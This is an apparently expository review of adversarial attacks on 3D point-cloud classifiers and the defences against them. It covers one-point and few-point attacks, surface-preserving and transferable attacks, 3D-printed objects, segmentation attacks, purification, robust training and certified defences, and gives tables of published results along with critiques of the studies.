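The table shows the results for ModelNet40 objects that each network had classified correctly. PointMLP was the most accurate of the four networks. The distance is the average Hausdorff distance. The last column gives the share of altered clouds whose coordinates all stayed between −1 and 1, the range of the original data.

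| Network | Success | Distance | Stayed within range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 98.7% | 0.845 | 41.2% |
| PointNet++ | 99.1% | 16.1 | 13.3% |
| DGCNN | 90.9% | 1.69 | 13.4% |
| PointMLP | 52.9% | 1.90 | 8.8% |

On PointNet++, the moved point typically ended up at a distance of about 16 times the object's radius. Such a stray point barely increases the Chamfer distance, which was only 0.00086 for PointNet.

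The success rate for PointNet++ also depends on which points the network samples. PointNet++ and PointMLP each process a subset of points, and the selection of that subset begins at random. When Tan and Kotthaus changed the random start after the attack, only 9.4% of the examples still fooled PointNet++ and 17.8% still fooled PointMLP.

Moving one point is often not enough to reach a chosen class. On PointNet, the targeted version succeeded 58.5% of the time for the second most likely class, 20.9% for a random class and 6.3% for the least likely one. A variant that moves more points until the attack works reached the least likely class 99.0% of the time, using 13 points on average.

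### What PointNet's maximum contributes

PointNet keeps only the largest value of each feature across all points, so one point can determine a feature on its own. Suppose a feature has the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 at four points, and an attacker raises the last value to 5. The maximum jumps from 0.3 to 5 and the average rises from 0.2 to about 1.4, but the median stays at 0.2. With 1,024 points, the same change would move the average by less than 0.005.

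Tan and Kotthaus trained PointNet with four kinds of pooling and attacked each version:

| Pooling | Accuracy without attack | One-point success |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 87.1% | 98.7% |
| Average | 83.8% | 44.8% |
| Sum | 76.7% | 16.7% |
| Median | 74.5% | 0.9% |

Max pooling clearly causes much of the weakness, but replacing it lowers accuracy. Other factors also affect the results. With a fixed 1,024 points, a sum is the average multiplied by 1,024, yet the sum and average versions differed greatly in accuracy and robustness. Some of that difference must come from how well each network trained or how well the attack's settings suited it.

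### Does outlier removal catch the point?

A simple outlier filter flagged 98.6% of the one-point examples and identified the moved point in all of them. Tan and Kotthaus concluded that their attack was not a serious threat to existing networks. They did not report how often the filter flagged clean objects, but a point 0.845 from its nearest neighbour is easy to find.

An attacker who knows about the filter has little room to adapt with only one point, which must stay near the object's surface because there are no other stray points to cluster it with. Attacks that move a few dozen points a short distance are more likely to get past the filter, although Kim and colleagues did not test theirs against one. To address this problem, *RDPA* concentrates the moved points in a few tiny regions and shapes them into structures that contain few outliers.

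### One point and one pixel

The two attacks look closely matched, since each changes one element out of 1,024. Tan and Kotthaus compared their 98.7% with a one-pixel success rate of 71.66% and concluded that point-cloud networks seem more vulnerable than image networks. However, 71.66% is about twice the best one-pixel rate on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, and the two attacks differ in important ways:

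| | One pixel | One point |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Colour, at a fixed place in the grid | Position |
| Limit | Valid colours only | None |
| Access to the model | Class probabilities | Gradients |
| Search | Thousands of trial changes at many positions | Gradient steps on one selected point |

Tan and Kotthaus defend the size of their change by converting it to grey levels. A distance of 0.845 is about 0.488 along each axis, which is about a quarter of the range from −1 to 1, or 62 of 255 grey levels. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is misleading about visibility because the moved point is left in empty space, while a recoloured pixel still has neighbours on every side.

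They also ran their gradient attack on an image network trained on MNIST digits, which makes for a fairer comparison. Changing the pixel with the highest attribution succeeded on 1.2% of digits when the pixel had to keep a valid grey value, and on 51.7% when it could take any value. The lack of a limit therefore accounts for much of the one-point attack's success. The attack still succeeded more often on PointNet, at 98.7% overall and 41.2% counting only clouds that stayed within range. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, though, and an evolutionary search might have found better pixels. The result also reflects PointNet more than 3D data in general, since PointMLP resisted nearly half of the attacks even without a limit.

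### Few-point attacks in 2025 and 2026

Ranking points individually ignores how they interact. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, therefore selected them as a group. From the 256 points with the largest gradients, their attack builds a set by adding a point only if the loss remains convex, or bowl-shaped, in the positions of all the selected points together. The attack minimises this loss, and on a bowl-shaped surface a blend of two moves gives a lower loss than the average of the two moves made separately. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

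The table shows the results on PointNet. The last column is calculated from the total ℓ2 length, assuming that all the selected points moved equally far.

| Points moved | Success | Total ℓ2 length | Movement per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.8% | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 98.0% | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 98.7% | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 34 | 100% | 0.52 | 0.09 |

The total movement hardly changes, so using more points mainly lets each one move less. The attack also succeeded every time on DGCNN with 62 points and on two newer designs, Point Transformer with 52 points and Mamba3D with 49.

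It is less clear whether cooperation between points explains these results. The test can accept points that do not interact, since a function such as a² + b² is bowl-shaped even though a and b do not affect each other. Tang and colleagues did not compare their sets with the same number of high-gradient points chosen without the test, or report results against outlier removal. In a small physical trial, they restricted the attack to neighbouring points, 3D-printed the altered region as a patch and stuck it onto printed objects. PointNet misclassified the objects when they were scanned again.

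*Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) presents a simpler attack that divides the cloud into random groups, tries a gradient step on different combinations of groups, and moves only the combination that best balances added loss against distance. The attack can pick different groups at each step, so the final cloud may differ from the original in many places.

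Deletion attacks now also target detectors, which must find objects in a whole scene before labelling them. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a toolkit for testing models that interpret lidar scans, removes, moves and adds points in some of its white-box attacks on detectors.

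## Less visible attacks, real objects and current 3D defences (2019–2026)

Newer attacks on point clouds fool classifiers about as reliably as the first ones did, but they leave fewer stray points because they also limit changes to the object's surface. Success rates for attacks that transfer from one 3D network to another have risen from a few per cent to about half. In published tests, recent defences restore much of the accuracy lost to attacks, but most of those tests used attacks that were not designed to get around the defence.

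### Keeping the surface plausible

An attack that limits only how far points move can still lift a few of them off the surface, where people and outlier filters detect them. The KNN attack (2020) therefore penalises points that end up far from their nearest neighbours. GeoA³ (2020), as Ji describes it, adds local curvature to the loss, which penalises changes such as a bump on a flat tabletop.

SI-Adv (2022) limits the direction of movement. At each point it builds the tangent plane, the flat plane that just touches the surface there, and moves the point only within that plane. Let n be the normal, a vector of length 1 at right angles to the plane. An attacker can make any planned movement δ tangential by subtracting the part that points along n:

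δ − (δ · n)n

On a tabletop with the normal (0, 0, 1), a planned movement of (0.03, 0.04, 0.10) becomes (0.03, 0.04, 0), and the point stays on the table. On a curved surface, the point leaves the surface. On a sphere of radius 1, a tangential step of 0.1 ends 0.005 above the surface, but a step of 0.5 ends 0.12 above it.

NormalAttack (2022) bends the surface along its normals and uses the tangent directions to keep the deformation smooth. HiT-ADV (2024) hides its deformations where the object's surface is complex and its curvature changes sharply.

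Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, examined which movements are hardest to notice. They linked each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and measured how much linked points differ in their movement h along one axis:

Σ (hᵢ − hⱼ)², summed over all linked pairs

Suppose four points in a row are each linked to the next, and each moves by 0.1. If they all move up, the sum of the squared differences between linked points' movements is 0. If they alternate between up and down, the sum is 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. The first change has a low frequency and shifts the whole row, while the second has a high frequency and only roughens it.

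Li and colleagues added perturbations of equal total size in ten frequency bands. The Chamfer distance hardly varied, but the earth mover's distance, which measures how far points must travel to turn one cloud into the other, fell as the frequency rose. This gives an attacker who wants to go unnoticed a reason to prefer fine, high-frequency roughness, although the experiment does not show which frequencies existing attacks use.

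### Changing an object's topology

Topology describes features such as separate pieces, loops and cavities. A mug's handle forms a loop, for example, and a hollow ball encloses a cavity. In *TOPO-ADV*, Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues (2026) built an attack that deliberately changes these features.

A point cloud consists of separate points, so persistent homology finds loops by growing a ball around every point and recording the radii at which each feature appears and disappears. For four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, neighbouring balls touch at a radius of 0.5, which creates a loop. The hole closes at 0.707, so the loop has a lifetime of 0.207. Stretching the square to 1 × 1.2 shortens this lifetime to 0.181. An attacker can therefore change lifetimes gradually and compute gradients for them.

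Topo-ADV minimises a sum of three terms:

L = 10 · L_cls + 0.001 · L_PH + 5 · L_geom

- L_cls is an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's margin, with κ = 0.05.
- L_PH covers the topology. One part compares a numerical summary of all the features before and after the attack. The other adds up the lifetimes of the 50 longest-lived features of each kind, which the attack first shortens and later lengthens.
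- L_geom adds the Chamfer distance, the changes in normals and curvature, and a penalty on points that move differently from their neighbours.

The published formula adds the squared difference between the two summaries to a total that the attack minimises. Minimising that difference would preserve the topology, so the formula is probably missing a minus sign.

After each gradient step, Topo-ADV removes the movement along the normal and limits each point's total movement to 0.55. It takes up to 300 steps, makes up to three attempts, and needs about eight seconds per object on a laptop. Nampoothiry and colleagues compared it with ten other attacks. These are some of the results for PointNet on ModelNet40, where lower numbers in the last two columns mean a less noticeable change:

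| Attack | Success | Change in curvature variation | Uneven spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved points (2018) | 100% | 0.95 | 0.297 |
| GeoA³ | 100% | 1.71 | 0.292 |
| SI-Adv | 99.3% | 1.46 | 0.306 |
| HiT-ADV | 100% | 0.47 | 0.288 |
| Topo-ADV | 99.9% | 1.23 | 0.012 |

The attacks rank differently on the two measures. By curvature, Xiang and colleagues' original attack did better than three of the four later ones, and Topo-ADV did much worse than HiT-ADV on DGCNN (2.85 against 0.19). For spacing, the ten attacks compared with Topo-ADV all scored between 0.28 and 0.39, and Topo-ADV's lead over them is so large that the figures may not be comparable.

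Nampoothiry and colleagues call the altered clouds "geometrically indistinguishable" from the originals. That seems too strong, because they also report a Hausdorff distance of 0.23, which is more than a tenth of the diameter of an object scaled to radius 1.

The topology term also contributed little to the attack's success. The attack fooled PointNet 99.19% of the time with L_cls alone and 99.09% of the time with L_PH added. With L_PH, the attack changed a measure of the cavities considerably but changed the measures of pieces and loops very little. However, Nampoothiry and colleagues did not measure the cavities after an attack without the topology term, so any movement of the points might have had this effect. Their results do not establish that classifiers rely on topology. The researchers also did not test the attack against any defence.

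### Transfer between 3D networks

The point-moving attack of 2018 almost never transferred to other classifiers, because it stopped as soon as PointNet gave the wrong answer. AdvPC (2020) adds an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs a point cloud, and requires both the altered cloud and its reconstruction to fool the classifier. AOF (2022) changes the cloud's low frequencies, so neighbouring points move together.

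In January 2026, Tang, Liu and colleagues introduced CoSA in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*. CoSA uses an autoencoder to describe each object with 384 numbers. For each class, it groups these descriptions into five clusters and takes the centre of each as a prototype. It then approximates an object as a mixture of its class's prototypes, for example 70% of one chair prototype and 30% of another.

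The attack keeps the proportions of the mixture and changes the prototypes:

z′ = (D + UΓ)α

D contains the prototypes and α contains the proportions. U contains three directions that all the prototypes share, and Γ sets how far each prototype moves along them. The autoencoder turns the new description z′ back into points, and the attack keeps each coordinate's change within a budget. With only three directions available, the attack is less able to exploit the details of a single network.

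Tang and colleagues computed attacks on PointNet and tested them on three other networks, including PCT, a transformer, and PointMamba, which reads the points as a sequence. These are the success rates on ModelNet40 with a budget of 0.18 per coordinate:

| Attack | DGCNN | PCT | PointMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved points (2018) | 1.4% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| KNN (2020) | 6.0% | 6.9% | 5.6% |
| AdvPC (2020) | 22.4% | 16.3% | 29.0% |
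| AOF (2022) | 29.4% | 25.7% | 36.5% |
| CoSA (2026) | 55.1% | 48.8% | 62.7% |

The first row agrees with the 1.9% that Xiang and colleagues found for DGCNN. Raising the budget to 0.45 hardly changed the result, because that attack does not use the extra budget.

Most of CoSA's advantage came from the prototypes. Without them or the shared directions, the attack's success rate on DGCNN was 27.4%. The prototypes alone raised it to 52.3%, and the shared directions added less than three points. Some of the effect could come from the reconstruction itself, because a mixture of five prototypes may lose details that a classifier needs.

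Attacks that transfer better are usually easier to see. A change of 0.18 along each axis moves a point by 0.31, or about 16% of the diameter of an object with radius 1. Ji found that attacks with small distortions, such as GeoA³, tended to transfer poorly. This fits the frequency analysis, since fine roughness is hard to notice while AOF relies on coarse changes. SI-Adv was an exception in Ji's tests. With a budget of 0.16 per coordinate, its examples made for PointNet reduced the accuracy of PointNet++ from 89.3% to 16.8%.

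Filters offered little protection against CoSA's transferred examples. On DGCNN, the attack succeeded 55.2% of the time after outlier removal and 54.7% after DUP-Net. Adversarial training lowered the rate to 30.1%.

### Printed objects

A 3D printer needs a closed surface, while most attacks produce only altered points. The KNN and GeoA³ attacks reconstructed a surface from those points, which introduced errors and often made the attack fail. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Miao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) avoided this step by altering the object's mesh directly. Its attack, ε-ISO, samples 1,024 points from the mesh, computes the loss for a chosen wrong class, and traces the gradient back to the corners of the mesh's triangles.

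To keep the shape natural, ε-ISO limits changes in Gaussian curvature, which it computes at each corner v as:

K(v) = (2π − sum of the angles that meet at v) / surrounding area

On a flat surface the angles add up to 2π, so K is zero. At the corner of a cube, three right angles add up to 1.5π, so K is the remaining 0.5π divided by the area.

Similar Gaussian curvature does not always preserve lengths along a surface, though Miao and colleagues treat it as enough. For example, a flat sheet stretched to twice its size still has zero curvature everywhere. Preserving lengths does not guarantee the same appearance either, since rolling the sheet into a tube changes its shape without stretching it. The attack's two other penalties, on uneven corners and long edges, therefore matter too.

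A scanner captures the printed object from an unknown angle and may miss parts of it. The attack behind the 3D-printed turtle of 2017 averaged over random views. ε-ISO instead searches for the rotations and other distortions that weaken the attack most, then adjusts the shape to withstand them. This search can expose a bad failure in one view out of twenty, which an average would barely reflect. Miao and colleagues printed altered objects, scanned them and reported that the attack still worked.

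### Scanned rooms and streets

A self-driving car has to interpret a whole scene rather than one object. Segmentation networks do this by labelling every point, for example as "road", "building" or "car". In *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) attacked three such networks on scans of rooms and outdoor scenes in which each point had a colour as well as coordinates.

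Attacks on colour worked better than attacks on position. These networks process only a sample of the points, and moving a point can affect which points they select or how they group them, while changing its colour does not alter the geometry. Colours also have a fixed range, so the image methods apply to colour with little change.

The strongest attacks cut the share of correctly labelled points from 85.90% to 6.75% for ResGCN-28 indoors and from 98.25% to 16% for RandLA-Net outdoors. Xu and colleagues also tried to hide objects by making the models label their points as something else. Success depended heavily on the original and target labels, and getting a board labelled as a wall was one of the easier cases.

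These tests were digital, with full access to the networks, and the outdoor data came from surveying equipment. Xu and colleagues suggest that objects, patches or laser beams placed in a scene could produce similar changes, but a real attacker could not set the colour of each scanned point separately. A lidar that measures only distance records no colour, although some vehicles add colour by combining lidar with cameras.

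### A common benchmark for defences

In 2023, Ji compared defences against eleven attacks on eight networks. The attacker trained a separate PointNet and used it to compute attacks on all eight. Average accuracy under attack was 67.06% without a defence, 75.19% with outlier removal and 78.4% with IF-Defense, which reconstructs the object's surface.

Hybrid training, which is adversarial training with three kinds of attack that add, remove and move points, did slightly better, at 79.35%. Combining it with outlier removal and surface reconstruction gave the best result, 83.45%. The test attacks included the three used in training, so this average partly reflects how well the defence handles familiar attacks.

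The benchmark's rules kept attackers from knowing the defence, so its results don't show what an informed attacker could do. Several attacks were also weak even without a defence. The point-moving attack of 2018 lowered the undefended PointNet's accuracy only from 87.6% to 85.6%, whereas PGD lowered it to 34.3%. With the combined defence, accuracy under PGD was 76.7%.

### Purification

Purification is an attempt to undo an attack before the point cloud reaches the classifier. Li and colleagues' method, PWAVEP, identifies suspicious points by how strongly fine movements of each point would affect the classifier and whether the point's distance from its neighbours is unusual. It deletes the most suspicious 1% of points and smooths the next 9%, or 10 and 92 points in a cloud of 1,024. It needs no training and lowers accuracy on clean objects by about one percentage point.

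Jung instead trained a small network, APC, to calculate a correction for every point. The training data paired clean clouds with versions altered by the KNN attack, HiT-ADV and point deletion. APC runs after outlier removal and takes 0.002 seconds per object, compared with 3.2 seconds for IF-Defense.

The table gives PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 in both studies:

| Defence | GeoA³ | SI-Adv | HiT-ADV |
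|---|---|---|---|
| None (PWAVEP tests) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Outlier removal (PWAVEP tests) | 62.3% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| PWAVEP | 80.2% | 75.5% | 66.5% |
| None (APC tests) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Outlier removal (APC tests) | 65.8% | 72.7% | 16.7% |
| APC | 83.3% | 85.0% | 85.9% |

Outlier removal still stops many attacks that are meant to leave no outliers. Its accuracy against HiT-ADV is 59.6% in one study and 16.7% in the other, so the studies must have run the attack differently. The table therefore does not show whether APC is better than PWAVEP.

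APC raised PointNet's average accuracy across the eleven attacks in Jung's tests from 6.0% to 84.7%, while accuracy on clean objects fell from 87.6% to 86.6%. It also worked against unfamiliar attacks, averaging 85.3% on the eight it had not trained on. However, some of the attacks were weak. Undefended PointNet++ stayed 84.4% accurate when the attacker added points and 80.9% when the attacker moved them, even though the attacker had full access to the network. PointNet++'s random sampling may explain this, since Tan and Kotthaus found that a new random start undid most one-point attacks.

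Neither purifier was tested against an attacker who knew about it. Both studies call their tests white-box, but only because the attacker had access to the classifier; the attack was not computed through the purifier. DUP-Net had looked strong in the same kind of test until Sun and colleagues computed their attack through it. An attacker could easily compute gradients through APC, which is an ordinary network. PWAVEP's choice of points is less smooth, but an attacker could hold that choice fixed during each step, as Sun and colleagues did with DUP-Net's filter.

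PWAVEP also relies on the assumption that attacks use high frequencies. A simple filter that removes high frequencies restored PointNet's accuracy to 70.6% against GeoA³ and 68.4% against SI-Adv, which supports this assumption for those attacks. Li and colleagues did not test AOF, which changes low frequencies and might be harder to remove.

### Training for stable predictions

Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, trained networks to resist attacks without showing them adversarial examples. Their method, MAPR, gives the network extra information about each point, such as the local curvature and the density of its surroundings. It also compares the network's predictions for a cloud X and a slightly rotated and jittered copy X′, and adds this penalty to the loss:

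difference between predictions / (squared change in the extra features + a small constant)

If the predictions differ by 0.2 and the squared change in the features is 0.1, the penalty is about 2, but it falls to about 0.2 if the squared change is 1. The network therefore learns not to change its prediction when the shape has hardly changed.

Alonso and colleagues tested five networks under eight attacks. Averaging their results over the networks gives these accuracies under attack:

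| Training | ModelNet40 | With outlier removal | Real scans | With outlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.0% | 67.6% | 25.9% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial | 57.5% | 73.6% | 31.6% | 42.7% |
| MAPR | 67.1% | 76.8% | 34.8% | 41.9% |

MAPR did better than adversarial training alone and took about half as long. But outlier removal with ordinary training did as well as MAPR on ModelNet40 and better on real scans. On those scans, MAPR raised PointNet's accuracy under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget from 1.5% to only 6.0%. The adversarial training was also limited to a single attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.05.

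The attacks targeted the MAPR networks directly, so this test was more direct than those of the purifiers. The test's strength depends on whether the attacker's gradients pass through the extra features, which change whenever a point moves. PointNet++ with MAPR was 61.8% accurate under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget but 47.5% accurate under a version that averaged gradients from several substitute networks. This is reason for caution, because a transferred attack that beats a direct one is a symptom of masked gradients. Ordinary PointNet++ was also slightly less accurate under the transferred attack (9.3%) than under the direct one (11.6%), so the transferred attack's settings may explain part of the gap.

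### Certified guarantees

A certified defence proves that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer, even if the attacker knows the defence. PointGuard (2021) classifies many small random samples of a cloud and takes a majority vote. If each sample contains 16 of 1,024 points and an attacker changes 10 points, about 85.4% of all possible samples contain none of the changed points, so the attacker can influence at most 14.6% of the votes. The winning class could lose that share and its closest rival could gain it, so a lead of more than 29.2 percentage points guarantees that the attack can't change the answer. A small uncertainty remains because the vote is estimated from a limited number of samples.

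The required lead grows quickly with the number of changed points. Kim and colleagues' attack moved 36 points on average to fool PointNet, and guaranteeing against that many changes would require a lead of about 88 points. Jung notes that such methods need 100 to 10,000 passes through the network per object, as well as extra training. A limit on the number of changed points also does not protect against attacks such as SI-Adv and Topo-ADV, which can move every point slightly and so affect every sample.
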